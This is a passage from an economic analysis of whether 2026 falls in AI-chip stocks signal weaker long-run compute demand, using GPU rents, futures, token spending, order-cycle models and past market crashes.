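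An index is therefore only safe to compare with its own past. Sources also disagree about which prices move first. Tunguz puts spot prices about 90 days ahead of contract prices, whereas SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have. Both may be true, because Tunguz uses Ornn's records of completed rentals and SemiAnalysis is describing price lists.

### Rents up to early December 2026

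In the three months to early December, Ornn's B200 index rose 40%, from $6.38 to $8.92, and SemiAnalysis's rose 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62, according to InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Ornn's head of markets saw a small, one-off dip in on-demand prices after the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, while Silicon Data's head of research found no evidence that the restriction affected demand. These firms sell price data and want a market to develop around it, but their figures moved in the same direction.

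Other reports point the other way. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic has handed back chips and that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, has cut its hourly Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11. The new rent is still higher than Ornn's B200 price, so a cut like this can happen without moving an index. Large blocks of chips are also rented through brokers, and those deals may never reach the price lists and marketplaces that the indexes use. Prices for different Blackwell chips can also move in opposite directions. In the week to 28 November, the implied B200 price rose 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises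 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Prices for longer contracts are more relevant to explanation B, that long-run demand has fallen. Between May and November the B200's spot price rose 28%, its 12-month contract price 22% and its 24-month contract price 14%, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief. Suppose both contracts cost $100 a year in May. By November the 24-month contract cost $228 in total and the 12-month contract cost $122, which leaves $106 for the second year, a rise of only 6%. Customers therefore seem to have expected the tight market to ease considerably by late 2027, but it is unclear from these prices whether they expected new chips or weaker demand to ease it.

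### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something that changes hands later. If traders could buy and sell futures on the rent for compute in 2029, the price would show within minutes whether a fall in AI shares came with lower expectations for compute. As of early December 2026, no such contract trades on a large exchange.

CME Group, the largest American futures exchange company, planned to launch two futures contracts on 5 October, based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 rental indexes (CME Group, 2026). Each would settle in cash and cover 730 GPU-hours, about a month on one chip, so a one-cent change in the hourly rent would be worth $7.30. Contracts would extend 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. CME's rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) plans contracts on Ornn's index, which ICE describes as the first to use only completed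 transactions.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, delayed CME's launch in September. On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, provided no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime. Trading is unlikely before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026). Smaller venues already operate, but prices from such small markets are weak evidence of demand for compute. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi was already offering a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). Ornn runs its own market under an exemption for small volumes, according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026).

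The regulator's objections apply to the indexes too. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market where buyers and sellers mostly set prices in opaque private deals, and a few dominant companies may be able to move those prices. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the regulator that indexes based on on-demand rentals would be cheap to manipulate because so few hours are traded. Tomasz Piskorski of Columbia Business School worries that related companies could rent to one another to create an impression of demand. Silicon Data also has a conflict of interest, because the trading firm DRW backs it and plans to trade the futures.

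Even in a well-run futures market, the last contract would end after three years, short of the five-year horizon on which the two explanations differ. Futures prices would also reflect only the rent that traders expect, which falls when either supply grows or demand shrinks.

### Tokens and what customers pay for them

Within days, marketplaces such as OpenRouter publish counts of the tokens customers buy. These counts are closer to actual use than any chip price. But tokens can grow far faster than the computing behind them, as they have with agents, so spending is the safer measure.

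In November, customers' paid token use rose 79% from October while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Flat spending on OpenRouter in the four weeks to mid-November also points to a slowdown, but one slow month after a fast one isn't enough to establish a trend.

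The average price can also mislead because it falls when customers switch to cheaper models. If customers buy half their tokens at $10 per million and half at $1, they pay $5.50 per million on average. If they then buy one-fifth at $10 and four-fifths at $1, the average drops 49% to $2.80, although no seller has cut a price. Some of November's drop may come from this kind of switching, which reduces demand for compute if the cheaper models are also smaller.

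Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, observes that token prices and GPU rents, which people take as measures of the same demand, moved in opposite directions during 2026. Both can happen at once because better software and competition lower token prices, while a shortage of chips raises rents. This squeezes companies that rent chips and sell tokens, because they need more tokens from each chip to break even. If they can't get them, they will eventually rent fewer chips.

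### Memory prices, South Korean exports and lead times

Every AI server needs a large amount of memory, and buyers typically renegotiate contract prices each quarter. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types, LPDDR5 and DDR5, to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier, respectively. Phones and laptops use the same chips, so a price rise may not come from AI. Memory makers can also create a shortage of ordinary memory by switching factories to the high-bandwidth kind that AI chips use. By November memory and storage prices no longer moved together, and some were rising while others fell.

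South Korea's government publishes export figures for the first ten days of each month, the first 20 days, and then the whole month. They include SK Hynix's and Samsung's memory chips and are among the earliest official figures on chip trade. But they measure value, which is price times quantity. If memory prices are four times higher than a year ago and shipments have fallen by half, the value of exports still doubles. Analysts should divide out the price change and adjust for the number of working days before using the figures to judge demand. Shipments also fill orders that customers placed months earlier, so the quantity will keep rising for a while after demand has started to fall.

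Lead time is the wait between an order and delivery. In March 2026, customers who wanted new Blackwell capacity had to wait until June or July, and everything due to come online before August or September was already booked. The Information reported that by late November sellers had unsold servers. Waits also shorten when factories make more chips, so shorter waits point to weaker demand only if chip output hasn't grown. Long waits also distort the figures, because customers may place the same order with several suppliers.

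### What companies report each quarter

A listed company usually reports three to six weeks after its quarter ends, so if customers cut back on 1 October, its accounts may not show it until late January.

Model developers' revenue is the most useful of these figures because it comes from people who use AI. Some developers disclose it between reports as a yearly rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, according to SemiAnalysis. Using this rate to estimate a year's revenue assumes that every customer stays, but Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Customers also move their spending between developers, so only the developers' combined revenue is a good guide to demand.

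A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed contracts for which it hasn't yet provided the service. The same demand can appear in backlogs twice, which makes them a less reliable guide to long-run demand than the several years they cover would suggest. SemiAnalysis describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler signs the lease with a neocloud and resells the computing to an AI laboratory. The neocloud counts the hyperscaler's contract and the hyperscaler can count the laboratory's, although only the laboratory will use the computing. Backlogs also depend on a few customers, such as Anthropic, and on how much those customers can pay.

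Capital-spending guidance is what hyperscalers tell investors they'll spend over the coming year. It shows their intentions early, but it's in dollars, so higher memory prices inflate it. Investors also infer plans that companies haven't announced. In July 2026 they took a report that Meta might sell computing to outsiders as proof that it had too much, and CoreWeave fell 14% and Nebius 17% in a day. *AI computing xstock panic over Meta rumour ‘erroneous’, analysts say* (Cao, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis called this a misreading and expected Meta's purchases to accelerate. The report about Meta was ambiguous because a company would want to rent out chips if it had too many, or if it was about to buy many more and found the cloud business attractive.

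Nvidia's supply commitments, its promised purchases from chip factories and memory makers, are the most forward-looking measure of demand. They jumped 63% in one quarter in the autumn of 2025, according to Quartz, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled over the following year, so they were a good early signal that time. But they reflect the orders Nvidia expects, and if it expects too many, it will be left with unsold stock.

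### When a price rises because supply is short

A high rent may show only that chips are scarce. Scarcity was part of the reason H100 rents rose in early 2026. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent as demand grew. SemiAnalysis is confident that growing demand raised rents more than limited supply did. Every available chip was booked, which supports this view, but rents alone don't show how much each contributed.

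High rents caused by scarcity also tend to attract more chips, which lowers rents again. At $8.92 an hour, a B200 that is never idle brings in about $58,600 in nine months. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 中财网, gives roughly the same period for a cloud company to recover the cost. Rents could then fall by a third as supply grows, without any change in demand.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

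Circular financing makes demand from AI users look larger than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer. The developer spends it on computing from a neocloud, and the neocloud spends $6 billion of that on chips from the chip maker. The neocloud reports $10 billion of revenue and the chip maker $6 billion, although no user of AI has paid anything. Anyone who adds up the industry's sales to gauge demand will count part of the original investment twice.

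Guarantees are harder to spot because no money changes hands at first. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion of them to support cloud customers, according to 中财网. If a guarantee lets a neocloud borrow, lenders have less reason to care whether it has found tenants, so the resulting chip order is weaker evidence that tenants exist. Even if every guaranteed dollar had bought Nvidia chips within a single year, the total would be about a quarter of Nvidia's annual sales at the latest quarterly rate. The guarantees probably cover several years, which would make the real share smaller.

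The chips that circular financing pays for often do real work, such as training a model, but it is hard to tell how much of that use would remain without the funding. Rents are an unreliable measure of demand for the same reason, because a developer with a supplier's money can outbid one that relies on paying customers. A useful check is to compare what model developers earn from users with what they spend on compute. If the gap grows, suppliers and investors are paying for a larger part of demand.

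### Contracts that customers can change

Customers who regret a signed commitment can try to give capacity back, pay less or take longer. For example, a customer with a five-year, $10 billion contract might use $2 billion in the first year, then ask to spread the remaining $8 billion over eight years instead of four. If the cloud company agrees in order to keep the customer, its backlog from the contract is still $8 billion, but yearly use falls from $2 billion to $1 billion.

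Subletting also leaves the backlog unchanged. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes brokers who believe that some AI start-ups committed to too much capacity. But SemiAnalysis also reported subletting in March, when chips were almost impossible to find and tenants could charge whatever they liked. Comparing the sublet price with the original rent shows whether a tenant is profiting from a shortage or cutting losses.

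Customers who pay part of a contract upfront have a good reason to keep it. SemiAnalysis's figures assume a 25% upfront payment on contracts of three months or more. When cloud companies start to accept smaller deposits or shorter terms, they have lost bargaining power, and this probably happens before the headline rent falls.

### Reading two indicators together

Price and quantity together show more than either does alone. Let Q be the change in compute use, P the change in rents, both as multiples, and ε the elasticity of demand. Then the change in demand at a fixed price is

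D = Q × P^ε

Suppose rents fall 20% and use rises 30%. With an elasticity of 1, demand at a given rent is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times its earlier level, so it grew only 4% and most of the extra use came from new supply. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand grew 16%, and with 1.5 it shrank 7%. Falling rents with rising use therefore usually indicate new supply, but they can also occur when demand has dropped slightly, if customers are very sensitive to price.

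If rents and use both fall, D is below 1 whatever the elasticity, so demand has weakened. If both rise, demand has grown. Rising rents and falling use suggest that supply has shrunk, for instance because data centres have lost power. These conclusions are about changes in demand since last month or last year, but explanation B is about demand relative to a forecast, so it can still be right if demand grows by less than forecast.

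When new chips arrive, customers leave the old ones, so rents on H100s can fall while total use climbs. If B200 rents hold up at the same time, H100 rents are almost certainly falling because customers are switching to newer chips. Cheap open models complicate this comparison. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that they keep older chips useful for longer, so firm H100 rents may reflect a shift to cheaper models, which is bad for a developer that sells expensive ones.

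If short-horizon investors sold and demand never changed (Explanation A), each indicator should continue as it was before shares fell. The predictions below assume supply grows as planned.

| Indicator | Delay | If A is right | If B is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spot rents | Hours to days | Brief dips at most | Fall while use slows |
| One- to two-year rents | About a month | Little change | Fall, with the longer contracts falling too |
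| Compute futures | None, once they trade | Distant months hold steady | Distant months fall |
| Paid tokens and spending | Days to weeks | Spending keeps growing at its old rate | Spending growth drops and stays low |
| Memory contract prices | Up to a quarter | No change that AI buyers cause | AI buyers refuse increases |
| South Korean chip exports | About ten days, but orders are months old | Quantity keeps growing | Quantity slows some months later |
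| Chip lead times | Weeks | Shorten only as output grows | Shorten faster than output grows |
| Model developers' revenue | One to four months | Combined revenue stays on forecast | Combined revenue falls short and renewals drop |
| Cloud backlogs | One to four months | New contracts keep their length | Fewer new contracts, and customers stretch old ones |
| Capital-spending guidance | Up to four months | Unchanged, unless funding gets harder | Cut, with customers as the reason |
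| Nvidia's supply commitments | Up to four months | Keep rising with orders | Stop rising, and stock builds up |

To use the table properly, an analyst has to write down the expected figures before looking at the new ones. Otherwise it's easy to mistake a 20% rise in rents for strength when the forecast was 40%, or to describe a slowdown in spending growth that everyone had expected as a collapse.

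## Why chip orders swing more than use, and what past cycles show

Several of those indicators, including Nvidia's supply commitments and South Korea's exports, track chip orders. Orders can drop by a third even in a year when customers are using more computing than ever. Cloud companies buy chips to meet growing use and to replace worn-out ones, and they buy fewer for growth as soon as growth slows.

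Suppose chip buyers own 100 units of compute, all in use, and a fifth wears out each year. If use grows 50%, they need 150 units and have 80 left, so they order 70. If use grows only 10% the next year, they need 165 and have 120 left, so they order 45, which is 36% less than the year before.

With g₁ and g₂ for the growth of use in the two years and d for the share that wears out each year,

orders in year 2 ÷ orders in year 1 = (1 + g₁) × (g₂ + d)/(g₁ + d)

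In the example that is 1.5 × 0.3/0.7, or 0.64. Use would have to grow 27% in the second year to keep orders level. If it grows 10% that year and every year after, orders fall from 70 to 45, then grow 10% a year and take another five years to get back above 70. A chip maker that built its factories for orders of 70 has a long slump even though use grows every year.

How much orders swing depends on how long chips last. The same slowdown cuts orders by half if a tenth of chips wear out each year, but by 22% if a third do. A short chip life is therefore bad for the hyperscalers that own the chips, but it steadies the sales of the companies that make them.

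Spending falls further than the number of units if compute keeps getting cheaper. If the price drops by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the rate inferred earlier from Roodman and Bye's figures, the 45 units in the second year cost as much as 30 would have in the first, and spending falls 57%.

Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a fifth of that capacity wears out each year, unit orders for chips fall once growth drops from 160% to below 49%. If compute also gets cheaper by a factor of 1.5, spending on chips falls once growth drops below 84%. Nvidia's sales could therefore shrink in a year when compute grew by 75%, although that price assumption is doubtful in a year of shortages, when rents have risen.

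### Overbuilding and double ordering

So far the buyers have ordered exactly what they needed. Suppose instead that after the year of 50% growth they expect another and order 105 units. Use grows only 10%, so they own 225 units but need 165. The next year, 180 of those units still work and use grows another 10% to 181.5, so they order 1.5. Orders have fallen by almost 99%, even though use grew 10% in both years.

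Shortages tempt buyers to order more chips than they need. If a chip maker can fill only 70% of its orders, a cloud company that needs 100 chips has reason to ask for 143, or to ask two suppliers for 100 each. When factories catch up, the company takes 100 and cancels the rest. Its total orders then fall by at least 30%, although it needs as many chips as before. Outsiders can't tell which orders were excess until the cancellations arrive, and the supplier may not know either.

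Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) gave the standard account of the bullwhip effect in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Under this effect, orders vary more than sales, and the gap widens with each step away from the final customer. Their article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, begins with Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and shop sales fluctuated only moderately, but Procter & Gamble's managers found that distributors' orders varied far more.

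Four habits can make orders swing more than use, though each is sensible for the firm that has it. Buyers treat a rise in sales as the start of a trend. They ask for more than they need when a supplier is rationing. They also combine small orders into large ones and stock up when prices are low.

The trend habit can be worked out exactly. Suppose a shop's sales wander around an average, and 70% of any departure from it carries over into the next quarter. Sales come in 10 above average. If deliveries are immediate, the shop replaces the 10 it sold and adds 7 for the extra sales it now expects, so it orders 17 more than usual. If a delivery takes three more quarters, it has to prepare for four quarters of raised sales at once, and orders about 28 more. In the model of Lee and colleagues, with ρ for the share that carries over and ν for the number of quarters a delivery takes,

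variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2a(1 + a)(1 − ρ), where a = ρ(1 − ρ^(ν+1))/(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.7, orders swing about 1.3 times as widely as sales when delivery is immediate and twice as widely when it takes three quarters. Long waits for chips therefore make both the boom and the slump in orders larger. A cloud company can't store computing, but it buys capacity ahead of the growth it expects, which has a similar effect.

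Orders swing even more for the firms that equip chip factories. In the earlier example, the cloud companies' orders fell from 70 to 45. If the chip maker's factories can make 70 units a year and a tenth of their machines wear out annually, they can still make 63 units in the second year and 57 in the third without new machines. Orders recover only to about 50 by the third year, so the chip maker buys no machines for two years. A company such as ASML could therefore get no new orders from this customer while people used 10% more computing each year.

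A cut in chip orders also leaves the buyers with more cash. On 14 September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, attributes this to investors separating firms that need ever more capital spending from firms that could profit by cutting it. If investors had mainly feared that people would use less AI, the cloud companies that sell it should have fallen as well. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the comparison is easy to repeat on other days.

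### Ten falls side by side

The table covers the best-known falls since 2000. Share prices are closing prices, and sales come mostly from company accounts.

| Fall | Shares, peak to trough | Orders or sales | Final use | Time for shares to regain their peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet equipment, 2000–2002 | Nasdaq Composite −78%, Cisco −89% | Cisco's quarterly sales −36% | Internet traffic roughly quadrupled | Nasdaq 15 years, Cisco 25 years |
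| Memory chips, 2018–2019 | Micron about −50% | World memory sales down about a third in 2019 | Makers shipped more memory | About 2½ years |
| Nvidia, 2018–2019 | −56% | Quarterly sales −31%, data-centre part −20% | Amazon's cloud revenue +37% in 2019 | 16 months |
| Nvidia, 2021–2022 | −66% | Quarterly sales −28%, data-centre part −6% | Amazon's cloud revenue +29% in 2022 | 18 months |
| Memory chips, 2022–2023 | Micron about −50% | Micron's yearly sales −49% | PC shipments fell about 15% a year | Just over 2 years |
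| Summer 2024 | Nvidia −27% | Nvidia's sales +17% in the next quarter | Rising fast | 4 months |
| Early 2025 | Nvidia −37% | Nvidia's sales +12% that quarter | Rising fast | Under 6 months |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia about −17% | Still rising | Rising fast | Chip index at a record by June 2026 |
| Early June 2026 | Chip companies lost over $1 trillion | Still rising | Rising fast | Under two weeks |
| July 2026 | Chip index −29% | Big buyers reaffirmed their plans | Rising fast | S&P 500 by mid-August, chip index not by early December |

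The evidence that use was rising fast during the falls in AI stocks since 2024 comes from token counts, which overstate the growth in computing. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later and about 980 trillion by July 2025.

### Telecoms and internet equipment, 2000 to 2002

A sudden increase in how much fibre-optic cables could carry, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone markets to competition, set off the telecoms boom. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and conclude that forecasts made in between were very uncertain and turned out highly inaccurate.

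According to the most influential of those forecasts, internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.5-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, collected actual traffic figures with a colleague and found that it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic grew about fourfold, while the forecast implied growth of more than 150-fold. Explanation B fits telecoms because the expected path of use dropped and never recovered, although actual use grew strongly every year.

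Carriers had built for the higher traffic forecast. TeleGeography, a research firm, estimated in 2002 that less than 3% of the fibre in the ground was in use. The Richmond Fed's magazine explained in early 2003 that traffic had grown more slowly than supply, so long-distance carriers fought for market share by cutting prices and spending more on selling. Volume rose, but the carriers still didn't earn enough to cover their operating costs and repay the debt they took on to build their networks.

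Orders for equipment then collapsed. Cisco, which made most of the routers that direct internet traffic, sold $6.75 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2001, $4.73 billion in the next and $4.30 billion in the one after. During the boom its customers had waited months for some products, and some of its orders were duplicates. Cisco had promised to buy components to fill its orders, and in spring 2001 it wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell. Its yearly sales didn't pass their 2001 level until 2005.

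Noam (2006), an economist at Columbia University, puts the telecom industry's accumulated debt at over $1 trillion worldwide and the loss in the value of its shares at $4 trillion. Capital investment by network companies fell by half, equipment manufacturing collapsed, and the industry did not stabilise until 2004. Noam also expected booms and busts to become a regular feature of telecoms, which is a reason not to treat the 2000 crash as a once-in-a-century event.

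It is less clear whether American business as a whole had overinvested. The San Francisco Fed doubted it because productivity performed exceptionally well during the boom, and thought the excess was in particular areas, such as telecoms and dot-com companies. McCarthy (2003), in *Investment Patterns by Type and Industry*, found that the industries that raised investment most in the boom cut it most in the bust, and suggested excess equipment as one possible reason.

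But deep cuts in orders after a boom don't prove that the boom was a mistake, because orders can fall sharply even when companies buy only the equipment they use. Suppose a fifth of an industry's equipment wears out each year. If growth in its use of equipment slows from 10% to 5%, its orders fall by 8%. If growth slows from 50% to 10%, they fall by 36%.

*Seeing Double*, a Richmond Fed comparison of the telecom and AI booms (O'Trakoun, 2025), concludes that demand for fibre eventually caught up with supply and that the investment did not go to waste. The people who had paid for it, however, lost most of their money. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and an investor from Singapore later acquired 61.5% of it for $250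 million. Because they had bought the company for so little, the new owners could make money at prices that had ruined the previous owners.

Some observers foresaw the recovery in use. In February 2002, the Los Angeles Times article *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom* called the collapse a normal shakeout and correctly predicted that broadband would revive the industry. It also predicted that the industry's revenue would double within four years. But American carriers' revenue was about $300 billion in both 2001 and 2006, according to the federal regulator, even though people were sending far more data.

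### Memory and Nvidia, 2018 to 2023

Nvidia's 2018 slump is close to a textbook case of chip orders swinging more than use. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying its video-game graphics cards. When coin prices collapsed, dealers were left with months of unsold cards, and Nvidia's gaming sales fell 46% in one quarter. At the same time, the hyperscalers paused after a burst of buying, and Nvidia's data-centre sales fell 20% over two quarters. A year later, data-centre sales were above their old peak. Amazon's cloud business, a rough guide to how much computing customers were using, grew 37% in 2019.

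Memory makers fared worse. Worldwide revenue from memory chips fell by about a third in 2019, even though makers shipped more memory than the year before. If shipments grew by 10%, for example, prices must have fallen by about 39%. Memory from different makers is largely interchangeable, so when buyers pause, prices drop until the factories are full again.

In 2022 Nvidia's shares fell further than in 2018, although its data-centre sales barely dipped. As in 2018, the weakness was in gaming, where sales more than halved in two quarters. Nvidia took about $2 billion of charges, mostly for excess inventory. Rising interest rates accounted for much of the rest of the fall in its shares. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by 2.5 percentage points between Nvidia's peak and its trough. If the discount rate rose by the same amount, the invented firm used earlier would lose 35% of its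 value, about half of Nvidia's 66% fall.

Nvidia's shares bottomed on 14 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks later. The shares recovered quickly because AI became an enormous new source of demand. An investor who bought at the 2021 peak, expecting games and cloud computing to keep growing, got the money back after 18 months, but mostly because of AI demand that the investor had hardly considered.

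Micron's revenue fell 49% in the financial year that ended in August 2023, according to Morningstar's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026). This is the only case in the table where final demand shrank, because people had already bought computers and phones during the pandemic. Even so, Micron's shares returned to their old peak in just over two years, again because of AI.

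By late July 2026 Micron's shares had almost tripled since the start of the year, but their price had fallen from 7.9 to 5.7 times expected earnings. Analysts' forecasts of its earnings must therefore have risen about fourfold. The share price rose less than the forecasts because investors remembered past cycles and doubted that such profits would last. A low price-earnings ratio at a memory company often means that profits are near a peak, so it is poor evidence that the shares are cheap.

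### False alarms in the AI boom

Since ChatGPT's release, chip shares have dropped sharply several times while Nvidia's sales kept growing. Nvidia's shares recovered from the summer 2024 drop within four months, but the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the chip index in the table, didn't pass its July 2024 peak until the second half of 2025. The drop in early 2025 began before the DeepSeek shock and reached its low in April, when President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The S&P 500 fell almost 19%, and since tariffs hit every industry, few people took the April low as a sign of weaker demand for computing.

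Worries about AI itself drove the fall in AI stocks in late 2025. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists that year's alarms, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's admission that an AI bubble existed and investor Michael Burry's bets against AI shares. Nvidia's sales doubled over the following year.

In early June 2026, chip companies lost more than $1 trillion in value after Broadcom beat expectations for its AI revenue but did not raise its guidance, according to Tech Times' *AI Chip Stock Selloff Erased $1 Trillion* (2026). A strong jobs report had also revived fears of higher interest rates. The chip index set a record on 22 June.

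Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, reports that the chip index fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. It ended the month 23% below its record even after rallying 8.3% in the last two days, which implies it was about 29% down at its low. Advisor Perspectives' *Momentum Trade Moves into Bear Market Territory* (2026) says no single event caused the fall and describes investors moving out of crowded positions. Higher oil prices added some pressure, since a worsening ceasefire between the United States and Iran had pushed oil to $85 a barrel, according to Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks*.

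Some of the selling was forced. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash when a borrower's investments lose value. One of its holdings, the memory maker Sandisk, lost almost half its value in July after rising 858% in the first half of the year. An investor who had held the stock since January still had nearly five times their original investment.

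Fund flows also point to nervous, short-term investors. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch. What’s next?* (2026) reports that funds tracking American chip shares took in about $12 billion in two weeks in June and lost about $11 billion in the week ended 24 June, the largest weekly outflow this century. That week includes the day of the record high, so the withdrawals coincided with the start of the fall and may have helped cause it. Individual investors then put a record $12 billion into such funds in the last week of July.

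But the differences between companies look more like doubts about the chip cycle than indiscriminate selling. Over the month, Micron lost 29% and Intel 35%, while Nvidia and Broadcom rose. TSMC fell 15% even though it had raised its outlook. Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer at Valueworks, told Vlastelica that the earnings explosion was unsustainable and that the real question was profit margins. That worry is about prices and orders some years out, so Amazon's and Microsoft's renewed promises to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over the next year couldn't resolve it.

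The broad market recovered from the July 2026 fall. The S&P 500 closed at a record on 13 August, led by chip shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Record as Semiconductors Drive the Gain* (2026), and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Hits New Highs on AI Boom Optimism* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite set a record on 5 October. The chip index did not regain its June record and by November had fallen 39% from it, so July was not a false alarm for chip stocks.

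In October the strategist Dan Greenhaus of Solus Alternative Asset Management asked "how many canaries have we killed in the coal mine", Ma reports. He meant that each sign of weakness in three years had come before new highs. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every sign of weakness as the end of the boom, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a boom produces false alarms until the real one comes. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 30% between July and October 1998, returned to a record within months and had more than doubled by March 2000. An investor who learned from 1998 that falls reverse would have held on through the 78% fall that followed.

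Greenhaus conceded that borrowing costs had risen since the earlier alarms, with bond yields at their highest in more than 20 years, and that he couldn't tell whether this was the breaking point. Borrowing costs were lower during every AI-era fall before 2026.

### What the comparison separates

Final use rose in nine of the ten cases, including the worst. Record use of computing, which people cite as reassurance in every sell-off, is therefore almost no help in telling whether a fall will reverse in months or take decades. It is more useful to compare use with the forecast that buyers built for. Internet traffic, for example, quadrupled but was still about 97% below the popular forecast.

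Orders are a better guide to how long shares take to recover. Shares took at least 16 months to recover when orders or sales fell, but no more than eight when Nvidia's sales kept growing. The July 2026 fall is the exception so far, since chip shares stayed down for months while Nvidia's revenue reached new records. Either investors expected a slump in orders that hasn't happened yet, or something else, such as interest rates or forced selling, kept prices low.

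An investor's return depends at least as much on the price paid as on being right about demand. Cisco's shares closed at $80.06 in March 2000, more than 200 times that year's profit per share. Over the next 25 years its sales tripled, and its profit per share rose about sevenfold, helped by share buybacks. The share price still didn't pass its old peak until December 2025, because investors were by then paying only a little over 30 times profit. Someone who bought at the peak and was right about the internet earned nothing over that period except dividends, which began in 2011. Someone with the same view who bought in October 2002, at under $9, made about nine times their money.

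In November, Nvidia's shares traded at 15 times the past year's earnings, a far lower multiple than Cisco's. But that multiple is reassuring only if the earnings last. If an order slump permanently halved Nvidia's profit, the same share price would be 30 times earnings. Memory makers' past results show that profits can be very high just before they fall.

### How far the record can be trusted

The ten falls in the table are a small sample, and they overlap. Five come from a single boom, and four describe Nvidia or Micron in two slumps, so there are closer to four independent cases. The falls are also all famous, so the table leaves out those that nobody wrote about, as well as products whose use declined for good. The market for photographic film, for example, grew steadily until digital cameras arrived, and Kodak's shareholders never got their money back.

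Fibre is also a poor comparison for chips because cable in the ground lasts for decades, so it could sit unused until traffic grew. Suppose 27% of capacity is idle, as in the overbuilding example, and use stops growing altogether. If a fifth of the equipment wears out each year, the surplus is gone in about 17 months. If only 2% does, it takes 15 years. Surplus chips should therefore depress orders for a much shorter time than surplus fibre did, but their buyers can't count on demand catching up before the chips wear out.

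O'Trakoun's comparison of the two booms has a different problem. Real investment in communications equipment rose 37% over ten quarters from the start of 1995, and investment in the AI-related categories rose 23% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. But the AI-related categories include all information-processing equipment and software, about $1.2 trillion a year before the boom, which makes growth in AI hardware hard to see. Construction gives a clearer comparison. Spending on data centres almost tripled in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, whereas spending on telecom buildings and lines was flat at the same stage and surged only in 1999. O'Trakoun declines to predict whether AI will repeat the telecom bust.

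Telecom carriers had built with borrowed money and had to sell at any price to pay their lenders. The hyperscalers that paused in 2018 were buying chips with their own cash, so they could wait a few quarters and start buying again. AI companies today fall between the two, with the neoclouds closer to the carriers.

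## How a fall in share prices can itself reduce compute demand

When AI companies depend on outside money, share prices can affect how much compute the world uses. So far we have treated explanations A and B as mutually exclusive, because expected compute use either stayed the same or fell. But suppose hedge funds sell a neocloud's shares for reasons unrelated to computing, and the neocloud then can't raise the money for chips it had planned to buy. The fall began as explanation A describes, but a forecaster who knows about the cancelled purchase should now expect less compute use.

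When a model developer runs short of money, it rents less compute and rental prices fall. A shortage of money among data centre builders raises rental prices instead, because fewer chips come into service. Either shortage can reduce the amount of compute used, but only the developer's reduces demand at a given price.

### New shares and new debt

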